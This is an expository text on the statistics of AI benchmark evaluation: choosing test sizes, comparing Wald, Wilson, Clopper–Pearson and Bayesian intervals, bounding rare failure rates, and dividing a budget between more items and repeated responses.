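Suppose an evaluator correctly guesses that a model's accuracy is 99 per cent and wants a margin of two points. The formula gives 96 items. Three failures would give a score of 96.9 per cent, so the score is within the margin only if the model fails at most two items. The probability of this is 92.8 per cent, which is below the intended 95 per cent.

Every score outside the margin here is too low, since no score can exceed 100 per cent. Adding five items, for a total of 101, raises the probability of a score within the margin to 98.1 per cent, because three failures then give a score of 97.03 per cent, which is close enough. The normal curve is smooth and symmetric, so it can't reproduce this sudden rise or the one-sided errors.

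A shortfall of two percentage points in the confidence level is fairly mild given how poor the approximation is at this accuracy. The calculation benefited from using the true variance, which an evaluator doesn't know.

### When the reported interval fails

After the test, evaluators usually put the score s in place of p and report

s ± z√(s(1 − s)/n)

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. Its width depends on the score, so an unrepresentative score produces an unrepresentative width as well.

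With 100 items and a true accuracy of 0.99, the model passes every item with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The estimated variance is then 1 × 0 = 0, so the interval has zero width at 100 per cent and excludes the true accuracy. Across all possible scores, the 95 per cent interval contains the true accuracy only 63 per cent of the time.

Less extreme scores show the same problem. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.9 and there are again 100 items. A score of 96 per cent gives an interval from 92.2 to 99.8, which excludes the true accuracy. A score of 84 per cent is just as far from the true accuracy, but its interval, from 76.8 to 91.2, contains it because a lower score makes the interval wider. As a result, the interval lies entirely above the true accuracy in 5.8 per cent of tests and entirely below it in 1.0 per cent. Intervals that miss therefore usually overstate the model's accuracy,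 which is the more awkward error for an evaluator.

The next table shows the two failures separately for a test of 100 items. The third column uses the margin calculated from the true accuracy, and the last column uses the Wald interval calculated from the score.

| True accuracy | Margin from the formula | Score falls within the margin | Wald interval contains the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
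| 0.5 | 9.8 points | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.9 | 5.9 points | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| 0.95 | 4.3 points | 96.6% | 87.7% |
| 0.99 | 2.0 points | 92.1% | 63.3% |

Coverage doesn't improve steadily with more items. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated coverage exactly for many combinations of accuracy and sample size. At an accuracy of 0.5, coverage of the 95 per cent Wald interval is 95.1 per cent with 17 items, 90.4 per cent with 18 and 91.9 per cent with 40. With 100 items, coverage is 95.2 per cent if the model fails 10.6 per cent of the time, but 91.1 per cent if it fails 10.7 per cent.

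Their most striking case is a model with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, and so a true accuracy of 99.5 per cent. Coverage climbs slowly to 94.5 per cent at 591 items, then drops to 79.2 per cent at 592 because of what happens when the model fails exactly one item. With 591 items, the lower end of the resulting interval is just below 99.5 per cent, so the interval contains the true accuracy. With 592 items, the lower end is just above 99.5 per cent, so the interval misses it. The model fails exactly one item about 15 per cent of the time, which accounts for the drop in coverage.

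Brown and colleagues attribute the errors to the discreteness of the score and the skewness of its distribution, with discreteness the larger cause for two-sided intervals. Skewness can matter more for one-sided claims, such as that a model's accuracy is at least 95 per cent.

Recent work on AI evaluation has found the same problem. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that the Wald interval's coverage was volatile, and particularly low for small tests and high accuracies. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) examined agents that operate a computer, whose success rate on a given task set-up tends to be close to 0 or 1. With three runs per set-up, which is typical in that field, the nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true rate only 25 per cent of the time, because the interval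 has zero width whenever all three runs receive the same grade.

### Simulations of small benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT [central limit theorem] in LLM Evals*, tested these intervals on 80,000 simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 sets of independent pass-or-fail grades at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80 to 99.5 per cent and counted how often each kind contained the true accuracy. Repeating the experiment five times with different random seeds changed the coverage by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

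The Wald intervals fell short of their nominal coverage at every size, most severely at the smallest. With 100 items, the nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true accuracy 92.5 per cent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which the team built from 10,000 random resamples of each set of grades, also fell well short. When a model passes all 100 items, the bootstrap interval still has zero width, because every resample also contains 100 passes. Both kinds of interval were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved.

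The figure of 92.5 per cent is an average over all accuracies and depends heavily on the extremes. When accuracies are spread evenly from 0 to 1, every number of passes from 0 to N is equally likely, so a share 2/(N + 1) of the simulated benchmarks has only passes or only failures. That share is half with 3 items, 18 per cent with 10, 6.5 per cent with 30 and 2 per cent with 100. If the intervals for that last 2 per cent had contained the true accuracy at the nominal rate, coverage with 100 items would have been about 94.4 per cent. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from models that pass or fail every item. With 100 items, the shortfall is much smaller than average for a model of middling accuracy and much larger for one near 100 per cent.

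Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, both of which had close to the correct coverage at all four sizes. The Bayesian intervals assume that every accuracy is equally likely beforehand, and the main experiment drew its simulated accuracies from that same distribution, which guarantees that their average coverage is correct. The Wilson interval makes no such assumption, so its success is better evidence that it works. The failure of the Wald interval doesn't depend on this match either.

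The appendix contains fairer tests, in which Bowyer and colleagues kept the same Bayesian assumption but drew the accuracies from distributions concentrated around 50, 83 or 17 per cent. With this mismatch, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, though the excess width shrank fairly quickly as the number of items grew. Their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the Wald intervals. The results were much the same when the team fixed the accuracy at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 and simulated 3,000 benchmarks for each.

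The textbook correction for small samples is to replace z with a larger value from Student's t-distribution. This doesn't help when all the grades are the same, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval has no width whatever the multiplier. In simulations comparing two models, Bowyer and colleagues found that the correction improved coverage only by making the intervals uselessly wide, more than 100 percentage points for the smallest tests.

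### The case for the simple standard error

Miller recommends the standard error from the central limit theorem for all benchmarks with many questions, mainly because the method is general. It handles pass-or-fail grades, partial credit and differences between two models, and Miller extends it to related items with a clustered standard error. Readers can compute an interval themselves from a score and its standard error. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

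The same paper suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. That number is based on a sample-size calculation, not a test of the normal approximation. With invented but plausible variances, detecting a three-point difference between two models 80 per cent of the time takes 969 questions.

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, says that benchmarks often have hundreds or thousands of unrelated questions. Bowyer and colleagues reply that many newer ones are much smaller, because expert questions and long tasks are expensive. They cite a mathematics competition with 15 problems, a set of 75 machine-learning contests, and a collection of about 300 research-level mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, they found that some real models' Wald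 intervals had zero width or extended above 100 per cent. For example, a score of 17 out of 20 gives an interval from 69 to 101 per cent.

Miller and Bowyer and colleagues disagree only about benchmarks with tens to a few hundred items. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of items, and Miller recommends it only for large numbers of questions. For the smaller benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and perform no worse in large samples, so evaluators gain nothing by deciding case by case whether a benchmark is large enough for the approximation. This argument is persuasive for the accuracy of a single model but weaker for comparisons, because Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for comparing two models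 on the same items deteriorates beyond about 125 items. Like Bowyer and colleagues, however, Arawjo warns against using bootstrap intervals on small tests.

The number of items alone doesn't settle the question, though both sides frame it that way. A benchmark of 1,000 items meets Miller's recommendation, yet a model with an accuracy of 99.9 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of passing all of them and getting an interval of zero width. The expected numbers of passes and failures matter more. Textbooks often require both np and n(1 − p) to be at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues showed that even in the limit of very large samples, coverage can still fall to 87.5 per cent or lower with a threshold of 5, and to 92.6 per cent or lower with a threshold of 10. An evaluator also can't check either rule without knowing p, which is the accuracy being estimated.

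The sample-size formula works well for planning when accuracy is between about 10 and 90 per cent and the margin is a few points, because the actual confidence level is then close to the stated one. For a single score on pass-or-fail items, the Wilson interval is preferable to the Wald interval because it uses the same two inputs, the score and the number of items, and doesn't shrink to zero width when a model passes every item.

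## Sizing a test with few items or an accuracy near 0 or 100 per cent

The Wilson interval and the other alternatives to the Wald interval have a sensible width even when a model answers 20 out of 20 items correctly.

### How the better intervals are built

The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, contains every accuracy p that satisfies

|s − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

where s is the score. The standard error on the right is the one the test would have if the accuracy were p, so it isn't zero merely because s is 1. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

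(s + z²/(2n) ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

After a perfect score, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 20 items at 95 per cent confidence, that is 20/23.84, or 83.9 per cent.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, replaces the normal approximation with exact binomial probabilities. If the model passes k items, the lower end is the accuracy at which the probability of k or more passes is δ/2. The upper end is the accuracy at which the probability of k or fewer passes is δ/2. With 20 passes out of 20, the lower end is the value of p for which p²⁰ = 0.025, or 83.2 per cent, and the upper end is 100 per cent.

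A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which accuracies are plausible before the test. A Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is convenient for pass-or-fail grades because after k passes and n − k failures it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The prior therefore adds a to the count of passes and b to the count of failures. The uniform prior, which treats every accuracy as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). After 20 passes and no failures it becomes Beta(21, 1), and cutting 2.5 per cent of the probability from each end leaves an interval from 83.9 to 99.9 per cent.

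| 95% interval | 20 passes out of 20 | 17 passes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 100 to 100 | 69.4 to 100.6 |
| Wilson | 83.9 to 100 | 64.0 to 94.8 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83.2 to 100 | 62.1 to 96.8 |
| Beta, uniform prior | 83.9 to 99.9 | 63.7 to 94.6 |

### What each interval guarantees

Only the Clopper–Pearson interval has coverage of at least 95 per cent for every accuracy and every number of items. This guarantee requires the number of passes to follow a binomial distribution, which it does for generalized accuracy if the items are independent random draws.

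Thulin (2013) calculated in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the guarantee makes the exact interval longer than the best approximate intervals by about 1/n on average, where n is the number of items, almost regardless of the accuracy or the confidence level. An interval five percentage points long from end to end therefore needs about 40 extra items. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" unless the guarantee is required.

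The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95 per cent for most accuracies, but it can fall well below that when accuracy is near 100 per cent. Suppose a model's true failure rate is slightly below 0.177 per cent and the test has 100 items. If the model fails one or more items, the Wilson interval for the failure rate starts at 0.177 per cent or higher, which is above the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only when the model fails no items, which happens 83.8 per cent of the time. Brown and colleagues showed that this dip in coverage persists however many items the test has, though it moves closer to an accuracy of 100 per cent as the number of items grows.

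If the prior is right, the Bayesian interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true accuracy, given the data. People often misread a confidence interval this way. For a particular true accuracy, however, the Bayesian interval's coverage can be very poor. With 20 items and the uniform prior, the interval never extends above 99.9 per cent, so its coverage is zero for a model whose true accuracy is 100 per cent. A common fix is to extend the interval to 100 per cent whenever the model passes every item.

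The Wilson interval is a good default for ordinary benchmark scores. For a claim that a dangerous failure is rare, though, the Clopper–Pearson interval's guaranteed coverage is worth the extra items, because the Wilson interval's coverage is least reliable when the failure rate is near zero.

### Planning with exact probabilities

The same binomial probabilities can replace both sample-size formulas. For a candidate n and an accuracy p, the probability that the score lands within the margin is the sum of

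C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over all numbers of passes k for which k/n is within ε of p. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n items the model passes. The evaluator computes this sum for every plausible p and keeps the lowest value, which is the confidence that n items guarantee. The size to choose is the smallest n from which this value stays at or above 1 − δ.

Chen (2007), in *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimation of Binomial Parameters*, proved that the lowest probability always occurs at one of fewer than 2n + 4 values of p. These are the ends of the plausible range and the points exactly ε away from a possible score. A computer can check them quickly. Statisticians had long thought an exact answer was impractical because there are infinitely many values of p.

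The next table compares Chen's sizes with those from the two formulas, at 95 per cent confidence and with no assumption about the accuracy. Chen's procedure stops at the first n that passes the check, so the table also gives the smallest n at and above which every size passes.

| Margin | Normal formula, p = 0.5 | Chen's first n | All sizes from here on | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 101 | 106 | 185 |
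| ±5 points | 385 | 391 | 401 | 738 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 9,651 | 9,701 | 18,445 |

The two middle columns differ because the number of passes is a whole number. Chen counts a score as a success only if it is strictly inside the margin. By that rule, with a margin of five points, 391 items and the least favourable p, 39 numbers of passes count as successes, and their total probability is 95.1 per cent. With 400 items there are still only 39, but the number of passes varies more, so the probability falls to 94.9 per cent. A 401st item raises the count to 40 and the probability to 95.4 per cent. As more items are added, the probability starts to fall again but never drops below 95 per cent. Coverage of the intervals jumps for the same reason, and Brown and colleagues note that only methods that add randomness can avoid noticeable jumps.

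At these margins, the normal formula gives an item count that is only 1 to 9 per cent too small, so using the exact calculation changes the count little when the accuracy could be anything.

The exact calculation is more useful near 100 per cent. For a margin of two points, 101 items were enough when the accuracy was exactly 99 per cent, but they may not be enough if the evaluator knows only that it is at least 99 per cent. At an accuracy of 99.03 per cent, a third failure among 101 items puts the score just outside the margin, so the probability of a score within the margin drops to 92.4 per cent. Checking every accuracy from 99 to 100 per cent gives 109 items, and all larger sizes also work. The normal formula gives 96 items and Hoeffding's gives 4,612.

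Some evaluators would rather fix the length of the interval they will report. For the Clopper–Pearson interval, Thulin gives a formula based on a guessed accuracy p and a desired total length d:

n = (2z²pq + 2z√(z²p²q² + dpq) + d) / d²

where q = 1 − p. With p = 0.9 and d = 0.1, it gives 158 items, compared with 139 from the normal formula for a margin of five points. This fixes only the average length, and the interval will usually not be symmetric around the score. For example, after 50 passes out of 50 it runs from 92.9 to 100 per cent, so all of its length lies on one side.

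### Showing that failures are rare

Safety tests often look for behaviour that should almost never occur, and often find none. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes the same situation in a hospital that stopped monitoring the hearts of certain low-risk patients. None of the first 100 had a cardiac arrest. The risk is evidently low, but 100 patients can't show that it is zero.

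Let f be the failure rate. If the items are independent, the model passes all n of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent one-sided confidence, solves

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −2.996. For small f, ln(1 − f) is about −f, so f is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and for the 100 patients it gives an upper limit of 3 per cent. The exact solution, f = 1 − δ^(1/n), works at any confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out this advantage for small clinical trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing the reliability of trained control policies, uses this formula to show that about 45 runs without a failure are enough for an upper limit of 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence.

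Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than 1 per cent of the time takes 299 items with no failures, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The two-sided 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval requires 368 items because it allows only a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end.

The one-sided Hoeffding inequality requires 14,979 items for the same conclusion. Its bound on the probability of a perfect score is exp(−2nf²), so the number of items it requires grows with 1/f², whereas the number actually needed grows only with 1/f. For a perfect score, the Chernoff bound equals the exact probability, (1 − f)ⁿ, so it also gives 299 items.

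The calculation also holds for benchmark accuracy, even though items differ in difficulty. The probability of passing every item is the product of the items' pass rates, which is never larger than it would be if every item had the average pass rate. The calculation assumes that the grader detects every failure.

A plan that permits no failures needs the fewest items, but even a very good model may get one item wrong by chance and fail the test. Permitting one or two failures takes more items but makes a good model much more likely to pass. The last column below is for a model with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent.

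| Failures permitted | Items needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The evaluator has to choose the row before the test. If they plan for 299 items, see one failure and then extend the test to 473, a model with a 1 per cent failure rate gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

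*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes, citing 1993 work on software reliability, that demonstrating a very small failure probability by testing takes very many trials. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 items without a failure. A perfect score on 30 items shows only that the accuracy is above about 90 per cent.

### What a prior adds and risks

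An evaluator with relevant earlier evidence can include it in the prior and use fewer items. With a uniform prior, a model must pass 298 items without a failure to give a 95 per cent probability that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. If the previous version of the model passed 200 similar items without a failure, and the evaluator adds these to the prior, the new version needs to pass only 98.

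Using fewer items is justified only if the new version performs like the old one. If its failure rate has risen to 1 per cent, it has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 98 items and being approved, compared with 5 per cent in a test of 299 items. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, its chance of passing all 98 is still 14 per cent. This is a problem for safety tests, which are often run to find out whether a change made the model worse.

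The choice between priors meant to be neutral also affects the result when there are no failures. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is a common alternative to the uniform prior and puts more weight on accuracies near 0 and 100 per cent. After 20 passes out of 20, its interval starts at 88.3 per cent, compared with 83.9 per cent for the uniform prior. When a model passes all n items, the posterior mean failure rate is 1/(n + 2) with the uniform prior and ½/(n + 1) with the Jeffreys prior. The first is about twice the second, however large n is. A report of no failures should therefore give an upper limit on the failure rate, and any single estimate of the rate should state the prior used.

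### Measuring a rare failure rate

An upper limit can't show which of two reliable models is better. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a small model, Qwen3-8B, completing a piece of code that compares two secret tokens. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Further training on secure code was supposed to make this failure rarer. But in 2,000 responses from each version, usually neither fails, so the evaluator can't tell whether the training helped. Measuring both rates well enough to separate them took a few hundred thousand responses, all to a single prompt.

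A margin in percentage points is the wrong target when accuracy is near 0 or 100 per cent. If a model's true accuracy is 99 per cent, a margin of one point allows any estimate from 98 to 100 per cent, so the estimated failure rate could be anywhere from zero to twice the true rate. A guess of 100 per cent, made without running any items, would also be within the margin.

The margin should instead be a share r of the failure rate itself. Replacing ε with rf in the normal formula gives

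n ≥ z²(1 − f) / (r²f)

Estimating a 1 per cent failure rate to within 10 per cent of its value (0.9 to 1.1 per cent) takes 38,031 items at 95 per cent confidence under the normal approximation. Chen's exact calculation gives 38,501 for the slightly broader requirement that, whatever the true rate, the estimate is within 0.1 percentage points or 10 per cent of it. Hoeffding's formula, with a margin of 0.1 percentage points, gives about 1.84 million.

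The formula is easier to remember in terms of failures. When failures are rare, the expected number of failures needed, nf, is about z²/r², so a margin of ±10 per cent of the failure rate takes about 384 failures, ±20 per cent takes 96 and ±50 per cent takes 15. Dividing the number of failures by the failure rate gives the number of items. Each tenfold drop in the rate multiplies the items by ten, and a rate of 0.1 per cent requires about 384,000 items for a ±10 per cent margin.

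This is a growing problem for benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, point to perfect scores on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10 per cent of that rate takes ten million runs. A 95 per cent margin of error of the same size would take about 38 million runs.

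They reduced the number of runs needed by concentrating on variants where failures are common. They turned school mathematics problems into templates with about 100,000 variants each, and found that failures clustered on a few values. In one template about juggling balls, 82 per cent of the failures by the model gpt-oss-20b came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. Their method, importance sampling, identifies the values that lead to failures and tests variants with those values more often. It then gives each of those results a smaller weight, so that it still estimates the failure rate over all variants. In the best case it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. It also distinguished two models with accuracies above 99.9 per cent, whose failure rates were 0.025 and 0.061 per cent. In these tests a failure meant that the majority of several responses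 was wrong, which excludes many one-off mistakes and makes the clustering stronger.

The method can't learn anything until it finds some failures, and Kim and colleagues left out the combinations of model and template where failures were too rare to detect within their budget. It also needs a population of items described by a list of variables, which most benchmarks don't have.

Reichherzer and colleagues make the model itself fail more often. They compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of text before and after safety training, then shift them in the direction opposite to the training's effect until failures are common enough to count. They then extrapolate back to the real model, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes roughly linearly with the size of the shift. With up to about 1,000 graded responses, they estimated rates down to about one in 100,000.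 Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. This is enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, but it is far from a margin of ±10 per cent. The method also requires access to the internal probabilities of both versions of the model.

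## Dividing the budget between more items and repeated answers

The sample-size formulas so far assume the model answers each item once. An evaluator can also collect more grades by having the model answer the same items again, which is often much cheaper than writing new items. But ten responses to one item carry less information about generalized accuracy than one response to each of ten items, because the ten repeated responses all depend on that one item's difficulty.

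### The variance with K responses per item

Suppose the model gives K independent responses to each of n items. The gap between an item's average grade and generalized accuracy θ splits into two parts:

average grade − θ = (p_i − θ) + (average grade − p_i)

The part p_i − θ is there because some items are easier than others. Its variance is the between-item variance V, the variance of the pass rates across the population of items. The part average grade − p_i is there because the model's responses vary. For a given item its variance is p_i(1 − p_i)/K, and averaging over items gives W/K, where W is the within-item variance, the average of p_i(1 − p_i). This part has mean zero whatever the item's difficulty, so it is uncorrelated with p_i − θ and the two variances simply add. Dividing by n for the average over independently drawn items gives

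variance of the score = (V + W/K) / n

More items reduce both terms, while more responses per item reduce only W/K.

With one response per item, the formula reduces to the textbook variance θ(1 − θ)/n. V is the average of p_i² minus θ², and W is θ minus the average of p_i², so their sum is θ − θ² = θ(1 − θ). The textbook variance therefore already includes the randomness of generation, and an evaluator who adds a further allowance for it counts it twice.

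### Counting repeated answers as new items

The most common mistake with repeated answers is to put all nK grades into the textbook formula as if they came from nK items. In Miller's example, pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. With 100 items and ten responses to each, the variance is (1/12 + 1/60)/100 = 0.001, and the standard error is 3.2 points. Treating the grades as 1,000 separate items gives a standard error of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points. A 95 per cent interval built from that figure contains generalized accuracy only about 67 per cent of the time.

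The table gives standard errors in percentage points for the same 100 items. Its last column is for benchmark accuracy, where the items stay fixed.

| Responses per item | Generalized accuracy | Pooled formula | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |

Repeating the same items cannot reduce the standard error for generalized accuracy below √(V/n), which is 2.9 points here, but the standard error from the pooled formula falls towards zero as repetitions increase. The thousand grades give the same precision as 250 independent items, and even a million grades on the same items would give no more precision than 300 independent items.

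Zhou and colleagues checked the pooled interval by simulating tests of 99 problems with five runs each, with variances matched to three of their models. The nominal 95 per cent interval contained the accuracy on new problems in 60 to 72 per cent of the simulated tests, and the accuracy on the 99 problems themselves in at least 99.6 per cent.

To calculate the standard error correctly, the evaluator averages the K grades for each item, takes the standard deviation of those n averages, and divides it by √n. The averages vary because of both difficulty and generation, so the evaluator doesn't need to know V or W. A 2026 post on the engineering blog of the job-search company Indeed reported simulations of this method with 200 inputs and five responses to each. Intervals based on this standard error contained the true accuracy 94.7 per cent of the time. Intervals from bootstrapping whole items,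 with all five responses kept together, contained it 95.2 per cent of the time.

Resampling both items and the responses within them adds generation noise that the item averages already contain. This widened the interval by about 30 per cent in Indeed's simulations and raised its coverage to 98.9 per cent. Zhou and colleagues also used this two-level method, but their intervals were less than 5 per cent wider because W/K was tiny compared with V on their problems.

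The same mistake can be made with Hoeffding's inequality. For generalized accuracy, the independent quantities are the n item averages, each between 0 and 1, so the sample size in the inequality is n, not nK. A margin of five points at 95 per cent confidence still takes 738 items, however many times the model answers each one. An evaluator who collects 740 grades by running 74 items ten times has far too few items for that guarantee, even though Hoeffding's number is usually larger than necessary. If the items' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score lands within five points about 83 per cent of the time. If the model always gives the same answer to an item and answers half the items in the population correctly, the figure is about 58 per cent.

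Repeated answers can reduce the number of items that Bernstein's inequality requires, because the bound depends on the variance. With v = V + W/K = 0.1, it requires 345 items for the same margin, compared with 787 when each item gets one response.

### When every response does count

For benchmark accuracy, the items stay the same across repetitions, so V drops out and the variance is W/(nK). Once the items are fixed, all nK grades are independent, and Hoeffding's inequality holds with nK in place of n, provided every item gets the same number of responses. Ten responses to each of those 74 items do guarantee a margin of five points for accuracy on those items.

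The textbook formula is then cautious, since it uses p(1 − p), where p is benchmark accuracy, instead of W. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give the exact relation for n independent grades with pass rates p_i:

variance of the number of passes = np(1 − p) − Σ(p_i − p)²

The sum that is subtracted measures how much the items differ in difficulty. It is zero only when they are all equally hard.

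A smaller variance does not by itself prove that the score is more likely to land within a given margin, because the shape of the distribution also matters. *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Hoeffding, 1956) proves that, for a fixed average pass rate, the probability that the number of passes falls in any range of whole numbers that includes its expected value is lowest when every item has the same pass rate, which is the binomial case. A test size calculated from binomial probabilities therefore gives at least the planned confidence for benchmark accuracy, as long as the margin is worth more than one grade.

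The binomial distribution can greatly overstate how much a score varies between runs on the same items. If a benchmark has 400 items, split equally among pass rates of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, its accuracy is 60 per cent. The binomial distribution gives a probability of about 96 per cent that the score falls within five points of that figure. The actual probability is above 99.9 per cent, because half the items produce the same result every time.

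To use this extra precision in a reported interval, the evaluator needs to estimate W, which requires at least two responses to some items. Zhou and colleagues estimated W from the grades and tested the interval given by the score ± 1.96√(W/(nK)). Its coverage in simulations ranged from 91.3 to 94.5 per cent, below the intended 95 per cent, so the interval was slightly too narrow, especially for the model whose responses varied least.

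### An exact score that nobody can certify

With only one response to each item, an evaluator can get a perfectly accurate score but be unable to show that it is accurate. Cheng and colleagues prove this for the narrowest of the three targets, the average over a fixed set of planned runs.

The argument compares two situations, each with 880 tasks and five planned runs per task. In the first, every task is consistent, meaning the model either passes all five runs, with probability 0.6, or fails all five. In the second, every task is mixed, and the model passes exactly three of the five runs. If an evaluator picks one run per task at random, both situations produce 880 independent grades, each with a 0.6 probability of being a pass. When the tasks are consistent, the score from these 880 runs equals the score from all 4,400. When they are mixed, the full score is exactly 60 per cent, and the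 sampled score estimates it with a standard error of 1.65 points. The evaluator can't tell from the grades which situation applies, so a valid interval for the full score must be wide enough for mixed tasks even when the actual error is zero.

A few repeats are enough to detect the mixed situation, in which two different runs of the same task disagree 60 per cent of the time. The chance of seeing no disagreement across five repeated tasks would be only 1 per cent. Mixtures in which runs disagree less often take more repeats to rule out. Cheng and colleagues turn the number of disagreements into an interval and prove that, when all runs of each task agree, its width shrinks at the fastest rate any method can achieve in the worst case.

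They tried the method on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, for 16 configurations of models and settings. One design used 880 outputs to cover every task once and another 220 to repeat randomly chosen tasks. The other drew 1,100 outputs at random from all 4,400. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times for each configuration. The design that covered every task gave narrower 95 per cent intervals on average in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6 per cent.

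The results without repeats closely match the theory. With 880 outputs, one per task, the mean squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling, but the interval was 56 per cent wider. Repeating about 15 tasks made the two intervals equally wide. The relative advantage stopped growing beyond 440 repeats.

This success depended on the models giving consistent results across runs. In the median configuration, all five runs agreed on 89 per cent of the tasks. The method gave narrower intervals than random sampling in only 6 of 144 conditions on recorded sequences of up to two agent episodes, and in only 27 of 528 conditions on recorded sequences of up to 1,000 responses.

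The interval also covers only accuracy on the 4,400 recorded runs. Estimating the pass rates behind those runs brings back the noise of generation, which Cheng and colleagues cover by widening the interval with Hoeffding's inequality. If half of the permitted 5 per cent error probability goes to this step, it adds 2.2 points on each side. A typical interval from 1,100 outputs was only about two points on each side, so the interval for benchmark accuracy is more than twice as wide. A claim about new tasks would need a further allowance for V.

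For a fixed benchmark, it makes sense to run every item once before repeating any, and then to spread the repeats over randomly chosen items.

### Choosing the number of responses

For generalized accuracy, the best K depends on costs. Let c_i be the cost of writing and checking an item, and c_r the cost of generating and grading a response. A budget B pays for n = B/(c_i + Kc_r) items, so the variance of the score is

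(V + W/K)(c_i + Kc_r) / B

Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on K, namely VKc_r, which grows with K, and Wc_i/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

K = √(Wc_i / (Vc_r))

Suppose an item costs $20, a response costs 10 cents, and pass rates are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then W/V = 2 and c_i/c_r = 200, so K = √400 = 20. With V + W/K as the variance, the normal formula gives n = z²(V + W/K)/ε² items for a margin of ε. The table shows the cost of a three-point margin at 95 per cent confidence.

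| Responses per item | Items | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,068 | $21,467 |
| 5 | 498 | $10,209 |
| 10 | 427 | $8,967 |
| 20 | 392 | $8,624 |
| 100 | 363 | $10,890 |

The first few repeats save more than half the money. Further repeats save little, and using ten responses per item instead of twenty costs only 4 per cent more.

If suitable items already exist and cost nothing to use, c_i is zero and one response per item is best until the items run out. After that, only repeated responses can improve precision, and they can divide the variance by at most 1 + W/V. In Miller's example that limit is 3, and a second response per item removes a third of the variance.

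The gain from repetition can be much smaller for real models. On the LeetCode problems of Zhou and colleagues, the limit had a median of 1.34 over 14 models and ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by 14 per cent, and no model's interval by more than 23 per cent. The models mostly passed a problem every time or failed it every time, which makes V large and W small. Repetition would help more on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty, or at a higher temperature than the 0.3 used for most of the models.

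With a typical W/V of 0.28 on those problems, an item that costs 200 times as much as a response justifies seven or eight responses instead of 20. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile once an item costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a response, but this treats K, the number of responses per item, as continuous. Going from K responses to K + 1 reduces the variance for the same budget only if c_i/c_r is above K(K + 1)V/W, which is about seven for the step from one response to two.

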